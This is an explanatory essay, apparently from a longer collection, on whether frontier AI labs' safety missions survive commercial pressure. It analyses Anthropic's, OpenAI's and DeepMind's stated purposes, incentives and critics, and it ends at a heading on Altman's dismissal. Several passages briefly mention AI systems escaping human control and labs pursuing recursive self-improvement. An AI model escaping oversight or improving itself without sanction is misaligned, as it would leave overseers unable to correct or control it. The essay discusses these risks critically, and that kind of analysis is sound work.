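# Safety missions and commercial work at frontier AI labs

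## What a frontier lab with a safety mission is, and how its motives can be tested

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable so far. Some also have a safety mission, a formal statement that the company exists to make advanced AI safe or beneficial for humanity, not only to make a profit. The best known are DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic. All three sell AI products and compete for customers, staff and computing power, and their leaders have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Former employees, investors and academics disagree about how far the mission changes what these companies do.

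Anthropic sells advanced AI, and in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, dated 26 October 2026, it wrote that this technology could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 90 of the roughly 300 pages deal with various risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the document "unusually candid". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same pages and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The company's conduct might settle a disagreement like this if there is a fair way to interpret it, but further statements will not.

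### Three labs and their stated purposes

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build machines that could learn any task and then use them on scientific and social problems. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind's current mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried that Google would otherwise control AI. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits, recounts that they set it up as a nonprofit lab that would make its findings public and royalty-free.

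Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left in 2021 to found Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had also fallen out personally. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

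OpenAI's mission is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. In its return for 2024, OpenAI cut a longer statement down to that one sentence. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had removed the word "safely", and that the word had appeared in every earlier filing. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied out the statements from 2016 onwards in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, and they show that "safely" was added only in 2022. An aim to help build "safe AI technology" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" had been there from the start, and OpenAI removed both in 2024. In 2018 it had already dropped a promise to share its plans openly.

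The 2024 edit to OpenAI's tax form removed language that a regulator could have held the company to, and OpenAI made it while turning itself into a more conventional business. Ebrahim takes the edit as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, but it is weak evidence for that claim. OpenAI had used the short sentence in its public charter since 2018, and Ebrahim himself notes that the company still discusses safety on its website.

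### Why the mission needs investors

Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost more than $100 million. Spending has since grown to a different order of magnitude, most of it on specialised chips, data centres and electricity. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Serving customers is also expensive. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson explains that a web search costs Google next to nothing, whereas the computing for each answer from a large language model is a meaningful expense.

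OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, whose total investment had passed $13 billion by 2024. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. No charity has raised sums like these from donations. Investors who put in this much expect a return, so the lab needs paying customers, and customers tend to go to whichever lab has the best model. Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

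The contracts also create pressure. Some of Anthropic's computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, according to Mills, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A lab that held back a model for six months to test it would still owe those payments. In the February interview, Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than its competitors. The accounts make the commercial pressure easy to believe, but the claim about safety work is a chief executive's testimony about his own company.

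### Mission drift and motivated reasoning

Mission drift happens when the demands of an organisation's funders or customers gradually replace its founding purpose. It rarely involves anyone formally proposing to give up the mission. An organisation takes money with mild conditions, adds a product to meet those conditions, and hires people to sell the product. After some years, most of its staff are doing work that the founders would not have recognised as the organisation's purpose.

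Boeing is a well-documented example of how commercial pressure can weaken safety work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the system on the MAX differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. Boeing had no charitable mission to abandon, and what drifted was its engineering culture. The same mechanism still applies to labs with a safety mission, because safety work adds cost and delay inside a company. The paper also notes that staff may keep performing the rituals of risk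 management after those rituals have stopped reducing risk.

They also advise investigators to assume that the people involved were acting in good faith. This makes the problem harder, because people acting in good faith can still engage in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion that suits their interests while believing that the evidence led them there. In the standard account, published in 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people need a case that would persuade a reasonable observer before they can believe what they want to, so they search their memory and the evidence selectively until they have one. In an experiment in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, assigned them at random to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side, and paid them for predicting the judge's award accurately. Students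 on the plaintiff's side predicted markedly higher awards than those on the defendant's side. The gap shrank when students learned their side only after reading the file, which suggests that self-interest had biased how the others read it.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held $232 billion of its shares when trading began, or about $44 million each on average, though the true distribution is surely very uneven. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that holdings of this size could influence how staff approach safety decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that people in the Silicon Valley "bubble" really do think they are working for the good of humanity, and so may not ask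 how anyone would measure the benefit. Both remarks are informed conjecture, since neither scholar offers a measurement of the effect.

Critics are open to the same suspicion. Someone who resigned in protest, or built a career on warning about a company, would also find it painful to change their mind.

### Why sincerity is hard to observe

Spending on safety does not by itself reveal a lab's motives, because safety also has commercial benefits. Businesses prefer a model that does not leak their data or embarrass them. A safety mission attracts staff, and Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. It can also shape regulation to a lab's advantage, since strict rules are less of a burden on a company that already follows them. *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, sorts firms'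 conduct by motive. Near the bottom of its scale, it places AI firms that attacked rivals' open model releases on ethical grounds while expanding their own closed platforms. It ranks "competitive safety signalling" higher, where a firm stresses its safety methods partly to stand out, and gives Anthropic as the example.

Anthropic would not necessarily object to that label. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", the idea behind its "race to the top". If the plan works, careful behaviour becomes profitable, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is careful out of concern for safety or only for profit. Safety talk can also hurt a company commercially. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "political backlash" over its stance, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*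 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Economists and biologists use signalling theory to study when a message deserves belief. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies the theory to AI developers. It starts from the premise that a declaration of good intent is informative only if the companies that make one behave differently from those that do not.

Suppose, for illustration, that a committed lab would certainly publish a page of ethical principles, and an ordinary company would do so 90% of the time. Seeing the page should then multiply an observer's odds that the lab is committed by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If a committed lab would give up three months' sales over a safety concern 30% of the time, and an ordinary company 3% of the time, seeing a lab do so should multiply those odds by ten.

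Hence the interest in costly acts, decisions by which a company gives up revenue, time or competitive position that it could have kept. A neighbouring idea, the costly signal, is the subject of CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET defines it as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price on backing down, and distinguishes four kinds:

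| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | What it could look like at an AI lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Loses face or standing if it breaks a public commitment | A published pledge to test models before release |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Pays over time | Submitting to continuing outside verification |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start, may earn it back | Research into more interpretable models |

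A pledge is weak evidence of a lab's motives because the lab gives up nothing when it makes one. At the stock market listing in November 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. The company could suffer for that promise only if it later broke it and someone noticed and objected. Research that pays for itself is also weak evidence, because an ordinary company might have made the same investment.

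Rosenstock cautions that signaling motives through large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success, so a lab that made every sacrifice its critics wanted might no longer be at the frontier. Rosenstock also cautions that an honest lab can send a misleading signal, which is one more reason to judge labs by their decisions rather than their executives' private beliefs.

### Four questions to ask of a decision

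Cost alone does not identify a motive. A company can lose money on a safety decision by miscalculation, or because a lawyer insisted. Four questions narrow the possibilities:

1. What did the company give up?
2. Who decided, and could anyone have enforced the decision?
3. Would an ordinary profit-seeking company have done the same?
4. Did the decision last?

Enforcement matters because, without it, good intentions depend on whoever is in charge. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 share prospectus, Ortutay notes, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Public benefit status is firmer than a motto, though perhaps not by much, because the board itself decides how to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders', as Ebrahim points out. Comparing a lab with an ordinary company is usually the hardest part, since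 nobody can observe what a different firm would have done. Companies without a safety mission, such as makers of cars and medicines, also delay products with known defects.

A hypothetical lab, Northlight, has sales of $12 billion a year. Its testers find that a new model gives novices usable help with making a dangerous toxin. The chief executive announces a ten-week delay to build a filter. Six weeks later, a rival releases a comparable model, and Northlight releases its own the next day with the filter half finished.

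The sales team had expected the model to bring in $40 million a week, but Northlight had only enough computing power to serve half of that demand. Six weeks of delay therefore cost it about $120 million, or 1% of a year's sales, which was a substantial sum but no threat to the company. The chief executive made the decision alone, and no rule bound him. Nobody had the power to stop him when he changed his mind at the first sign of competition and ended the delay four weeks early. An ordinary company would probably also have delayed for at least a few weeks, given the lawsuits that a poisoning would bring.

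An observer should therefore become only slightly more confident that Northlight's commitment is real. The evidence would be much stronger if the board had fixed the testing standard in advance, an outside assessor had held a veto over release, and the company had waited the remaining four weeks while its customers left for the rival. This assessment doesn't depend on whether the chief executive was sincere, and he may have believed, on the morning after the rival's release, that half a filter was enough.

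## Why the labs say they build a technology they fear

Companies that warn of an AI catastrophe and build the technology anyway tend to defend themselves with the same argument. Anthropic has set it out most fully, in documents it published between 2023 and 2026:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how they go about it.
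3. Research on making AI safe requires access to the most capable models.
4. A leading company can influence its rivals and the law.
5. A careful company therefore does more good by competing than by staying out.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give much of this reasoning in one paragraph of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and which the company uses in training them. They admit that Anthropic is in "a peculiar position", since it believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and is developing it. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. Whether the bet is good depends on its premises, some of which are much easier to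 accept than others.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". It is hard to dispute that one company could not prevent it by stopping. If Anthropic had closed in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers would have carried on. The claim that governments and companies could not halt development by acting together is much harder to support, because they have never tried.

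In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that it is possible to build AI safely. The last two would hold even if a worldwide halt were easy to arrange. So Amodei wants someone to build powerful AI, provided they do it carefully, and would not prevent it even if he could.

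The January essay also criticises people who believe doom is inevitable, partly on the grounds that the belief is self-fulfilling. The belief that AI is coming regardless can be self-fulfilling in the same way. If several companies each start building AI because they expect the others to, their expectations will all prove correct.

### How much depends on the builder

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on the choices people make. He recalls that when he entered the field in 2014, some people instead imagined AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing internally, and whether the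 developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He concludes that "with the right choices" the risks can become "very small".

Few critics deny that a careless developer could make things worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this and also that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems. He objects to Amodei's further claim that good choices by developers would be enough, and complains that Amodei doesn't argue for it. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that the slowdown would probably have to be international. Amodei has called for coordination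 with China on safety as one part of a three-step plan, but Lifland is right that there is little about it in the November essay.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic was less confident than its chief executive later became. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said that in the pessimistic scenario its job would be to collect evidence of the problem and sound the alarm, and that in a nearly pessimistic one its job could include halting AI progress while safety research caught up.

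This gives the company a condition for stopping. Amodei repeated in November that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That point would be hard to recognise. *Core views* warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and says that the company should assume it may be in the pessimistic world until it has good evidence otherwise. The executives and staff weighing that evidence would have a great deal of money and pride at stake.

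### Why safety research might need frontier models

*Core views* gives four reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges between them. Researchers also need to learn how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

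These were good reasons in 2023, when few outsiders could get a capable model. By late 2026, anyone with enough hardware can download a model that is some months behind the best but far more capable than any that existed when Anthropic wrote the document. Much safety research can therefore be done outside the frontier labs. The newest models may still behave in new ways that outsiders will learn about late. But Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, which lets people study a frontier model without founding a company to train one.

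The premise also supports access to frontier models more directly than it supports selling them. Askell and colleagues connect the two by writing that commercial success is "central to our mission", because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. That is probably true, given what training now costs. But it also means that almost any decision that increases revenue can count as serving the mission, which makes the mission a weaker check on commercial decisions.

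*Core views* acknowledges that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and Anthropic said that it must make "every effort" to avoid this. At the time, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to accelerate progress. It was equally worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

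### The race to the top

The software researcher Andy Matuschak was unpersuaded by Anthropic's early statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*. His undated note points out that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic did not explain why they would resist. He also found no account of how the company's actions would affect other labs. This second complaint is slightly too strong, since the document does suggest that useful safety techniques might encourage other developers to invest in safety. But it spends only a sentence or so on this premise, and much of the argument depends on it.

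Amodei gives a fuller account in his November essay, where he argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. He also argues that responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match them, and that detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry. He calls this the "race to the top" and stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

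Amodei's main example comes from recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

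The mechanism is believable because AI labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't give an example of X or name a company that adopted it, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the rejected company a false impression of how much recruits care about it. The method is likely to work best for practices that candidates can see and rivals can copy easily. For example, a rival that loses three researchers over a missing safety policy can publish one within weeks, but it would need a much stronger reason to delay its next model by six months.

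Frontier safety frameworks are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. They are probably the best public example of rivals following Anthropic, which published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and DeepMind's framework appeared days before a second summit in Seoul. Anthropic's example probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

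Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others' practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that a company in second place can still exert some of this influence. If Anthropic's lead makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and if it could promote those practices from second place, Mowshowitz doesn't think the lead is worth the acceleration. He also considers the practices at the "top" far from adequate. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly but argues that its record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead, "validates the overall strategy".

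### Altman's and Hassabis's reasons

Altman made parts of the same argument before OpenAI existed. In a February 2015 blog post, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later made public through their litigation, he told Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter added that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough.

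In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 post for OpenAI, Altman gave another reason, which Anthropic relies on much less. He argued that society adapts better to a series of gradually improving systems than to one sudden arrival, so a lab should release its models and learn from what happens. He also thought that starting early might make the transition safer by making it more gradual, because computing power would accumulate if the world waited, and the first powerful system could then improve very abruptly. But this argument is weaker for a company that greatly enlarges the supply of chips than for one that uses the existing supply. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.

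Hassabis talks more about science. DeepMind had no comparable rival when he co-founded it in 2010, so fear of a worse builder can't have been the main reason for starting it. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. At Davos in January 2026, he indicated that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

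Hassabis therefore presents continued competition mainly as a failure of coordination, in which no one can risk stopping alone. Amodei thinks a general halt would be both undesirable and infeasible, and Altman has argued that an early start could be an advantage. An enforceable international agreement would remove most of Hassabis's stated reason for racing but leave much of Amodei's and Altman's.

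### A model with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers helps show what the argument depends on. Suppose one developer will eventually build a decisive system, one whose safety determines the outcome for everyone. If a certain careful lab never enters the field, the risk of catastrophe is 20%.

If the lab does enter, it has a 25% chance of building the decisive system itself, and its care reduces the risk in that case to 12%. In the other 75% of cases a rival builds it, but the rival has picked up some good habits from the lab, and the risk is 19%. The overall risk is then:

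(0.25 × 12%) + (0.75 × 19%) = 3% + 14.25% = 17.25%

The lab's entry reduces the risk by 2.75 percentage points, 2 from the chance that the lab builds the system itself and 0.75 from its influence on rivals. But another strong competitor also makes everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety research and for governments to act. Entry lowers the overall risk only if that hurry adds less than 2.75 points.

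Changing one number at a time gives the following results:

| Assumption changed | Risk before counting added speed | Most that added speed can cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.25% | 2.75 points |
| The lab's own system carries 18% risk, because care helps little | 18.75% | 1.25 points |
| Rivals learn nothing from the lab (20% risk) | 18% | 2 points |
| Rivals cut corners to keep up with the lab (23% risk) | 20.25% | None: entry already does harm |
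| The lab has a 50% chance of building the decisive system | 15.5% | 4.5 points |

The two sides disagree most about how much harm the added speed does. Amodei accepts that it does some but doesn't estimate how much. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks the harm is large, though he gives no figure either. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he lists three ways Anthropic has sped up the race: it pushed the frontier forward, it helped Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's (distillation), and it put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

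The harm from losing a year depends on what people would have done with it. Suppose the lab's entry brings the decisive system forward by one year. The lab should enter if another year of preparation would have reduced the risk by one point, but stay out if it would have reduced the risk by four. Someone who agrees with Lifland that safety needs many more years of work will consider each lost year more harmful than someone who thinks careful engineering is nearly sufficient.

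The same disagreement affects the 12%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its approaches. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". In the model, the lab's own risk would then be close to its rivals', and most of the benefit of entry would disappear.

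OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Both groups may have been right, but they added two strong competitors to a field that Google had led. Each group weighed the benefit of starting its own lab but could not control who would start the next one.

### Soares and the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an objection that doesn't depend on these numbers. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026), he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could build it more safely than competitors. He is confident, though, that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

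In the model, this means treating the rivals' race as something that can change. Suppose an international agreement would reduce the risk to 5%. If the lab used its standing to make such an agreement ten percentage points more likely, it would lower the overall risk by about 1.2 points, nearly half the reduction it achieved by entering. If it made an agreement ten points less likely by insisting that nobody could trust the other parties, it would raise the risk by the same amount. Zarkesh believes something like this has happened. He describes Anthropic's attitude to its competitors and to China as "dogmatic and hawkish" and thinks it has held back cooperation.

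Soares also accuses Amodei of evasion. According to Soares, when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He was apparently less direct on television than Anthropic was with investors a month later, when it plainly acknowledged the danger in its prospectus. If changing the circumstances requires public support for strict rules, the television audience probably matters more than the investors.

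Amodei's November essay, published eleven days after Soares's post, is the nearest thing to a reply. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development. The government could block the release of a model, or even its training and internal use, and this power would also apply to Anthropic. The proposal is an attempt to change the circumstances. Such a law could be a heavy burden on the company, though proposing it is a much smaller one, at least until a legislature takes it up.

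It probably would not satisfy Soares, since Amodei still rejects a halt. "Everything in your power" is also a standard that no company could show it had met. A more practical standard would be whether a lab uses its political influence to push for rules that would bind it, including rules that would make it lose the lead.

### Zarkesh and the altruistic case for staying ahead

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before he published his letter in late November 2026. He thinks the company was founded on a sincere premise and selects for altruistic people, but he argues that this sincerity makes the problem worse. People who believe their company will do more good than its competitors have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify compromising on safety to do so.

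The earlier model shows how this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the lab finds a shortcut that raises the risk of its own system from 12% to 13% but improves its chance of building the decisive system from 25% to 35%. By the lab's own estimate, overall risk falls from 17.25% to 16.9%, so taking the shortcut looks responsible. A second shortcut of the same size lowers it to 16.75%. The calculated risk starts to rise only with the third, and by then the lab has made its own system considerably more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out how rivals might react, which may include taking shortcuts of their own.

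These results depend on a low opinion of the competition. If the rivals' systems carried a 13% risk instead of 19%, even the first shortcut would increase the danger. Zarkesh likewise argues that the more charitably Anthropic views other labs, and Altman in particular, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds, so it has an incentive to stay pessimistic about them. As he saw other labs come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his own work had made the world worse.

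As evidence, he says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and that people there later came to think it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. The general direction fits with *Core views*, in which Anthropic worried about speeding up progress. But a sincere organisation might also change its strategy because its rivals got faster or because it learned something, and the sequence alone doesn't show whether the cause was one of these or motivated reasoning.

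The business analyst Ben Thompson, writing from outside the company, argues similarly in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the American government. Psychologists have studied a related effect. In experiments published in 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Later studies found the effect to be fairly small on average, and nobody has measured it inside an AI lab.

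Zarkesh's letter is one former employee's testimony, but his concessions make it more credible. He praises Anthropic's published research, its work on regulation, and its recent sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run. He also admits that he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. His new opinions warrant caution too, because he formed them over three months of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety people and the media, and these groups have their own reasons to think badly of Anthropic.

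The company's best answer is the record of sacrifices that Amodei cites. If he is right about that record, the company has not always followed the altruistic argument for staying ahead. But the record does not answer the point about rivals, because a lab could make real sacrifices and still be too suspicious of everyone else to support a fair agreement.

### What a lead would be for

CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, tries to infer the company's plan from its conduct. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would next pause and use its lead for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Then it would let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to end the danger from other developers.

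CA23 argues that this plan is deeply flawed but begins with the case for it. Securing humanity's future against catastrophe is very hard, and this is one of the few plans that anyone has laid out in full. If the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals is negligible, the plan might be the best one. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also describes Anthropic's models as better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. A stranger argument for the plan is that people today are not very moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to gather power for itself, though almost any group that trusted its own values could say the same.

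CA23 first objects that, on current evidence, Anthropic would have a lead of less than a month to use for alignment research. It could pause for only that long before its nearest rival caught up. If Lifland is right that the work needs years, such a pause would achieve very little unless rivals stopped too, and persuading them to stop requires coordination, which a faster model does not provide.

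Amodei would dispute this description, because he denies that the race to the top means rushing to finish first. He also says fully autonomous self-improvement would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A coalition statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) nevertheless accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. Part of this disagreement is about where ordinary use of AI in research ends and self-improvement begins. Amodei wants the law to draw the line by making companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A company with a one-month lead could then wait without losing its place, because its rivals would have to wait too.

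## OpenAI: a nonprofit mission and a commercial company

Anthropic's case for competing depends on staying near the front of the field. OpenAI, by contrast, promised in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit, that under certain conditions it would stop competing and help whoever was ahead. It has since reorganised twice to raise money, and each time its leaders said that the mission would still guide the company.

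### The nonprofit and its Charter

OpenAI (2015) said in its founding announcement that research free of financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. Nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but when it did, the founders wanted there to be a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Musk, Altman, Amazon Web Services and other backers committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

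The announcement, as reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), also said that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The copy now on the website lacks "safely". Someone may have removed the word just to tidy an awkward phrase, but anyone quoting the founding text should check it against copies kept elsewhere.

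When OpenAI had about 60 staff, it said on its website that its mission was "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits widely. Its Charter of April 2018 defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter changed the mission to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI added that it would consider this mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it, so it could in principle succeed without building AGI itself.

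In its best-known clause, the Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

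Few companies have promised anything like this, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, whether the rival takes safety seriously enough and how close it is to success. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI is unlikely to decide that it should help a company founded by people who quit OpenAI.

Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating on safety, and lists restricting output and dividing up markets among the likely concerns. If one of the three leading labs agreed to stop competing with another, regulators would probably want to scrutinize the agreement.

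### Why OpenAI capped its investors' profits

By March 2019 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a new company it called "capped-profit", which could take investment and give employees a stake. OpenAI said no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.

First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the last $500 million. Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on LessWrong, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the multiple was by then in "single digits".

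A cap on investors' returns of 100 times their investment matters only if a company becomes one of the most profitable in history, which was the case OpenAI had in mind. Altman later wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap the company might have an incentive to capture value "without bound" and so risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stake. In the paperwork, the company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

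In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was focusing exclusively on developing technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. This change of plan after a year or so broke no legal promise, and products brought in money for research. But from then on the staff had customers to keep, and the rules that put the mission first had not yet been tested in a serious conflict.

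### The dismissal of Sam Altman

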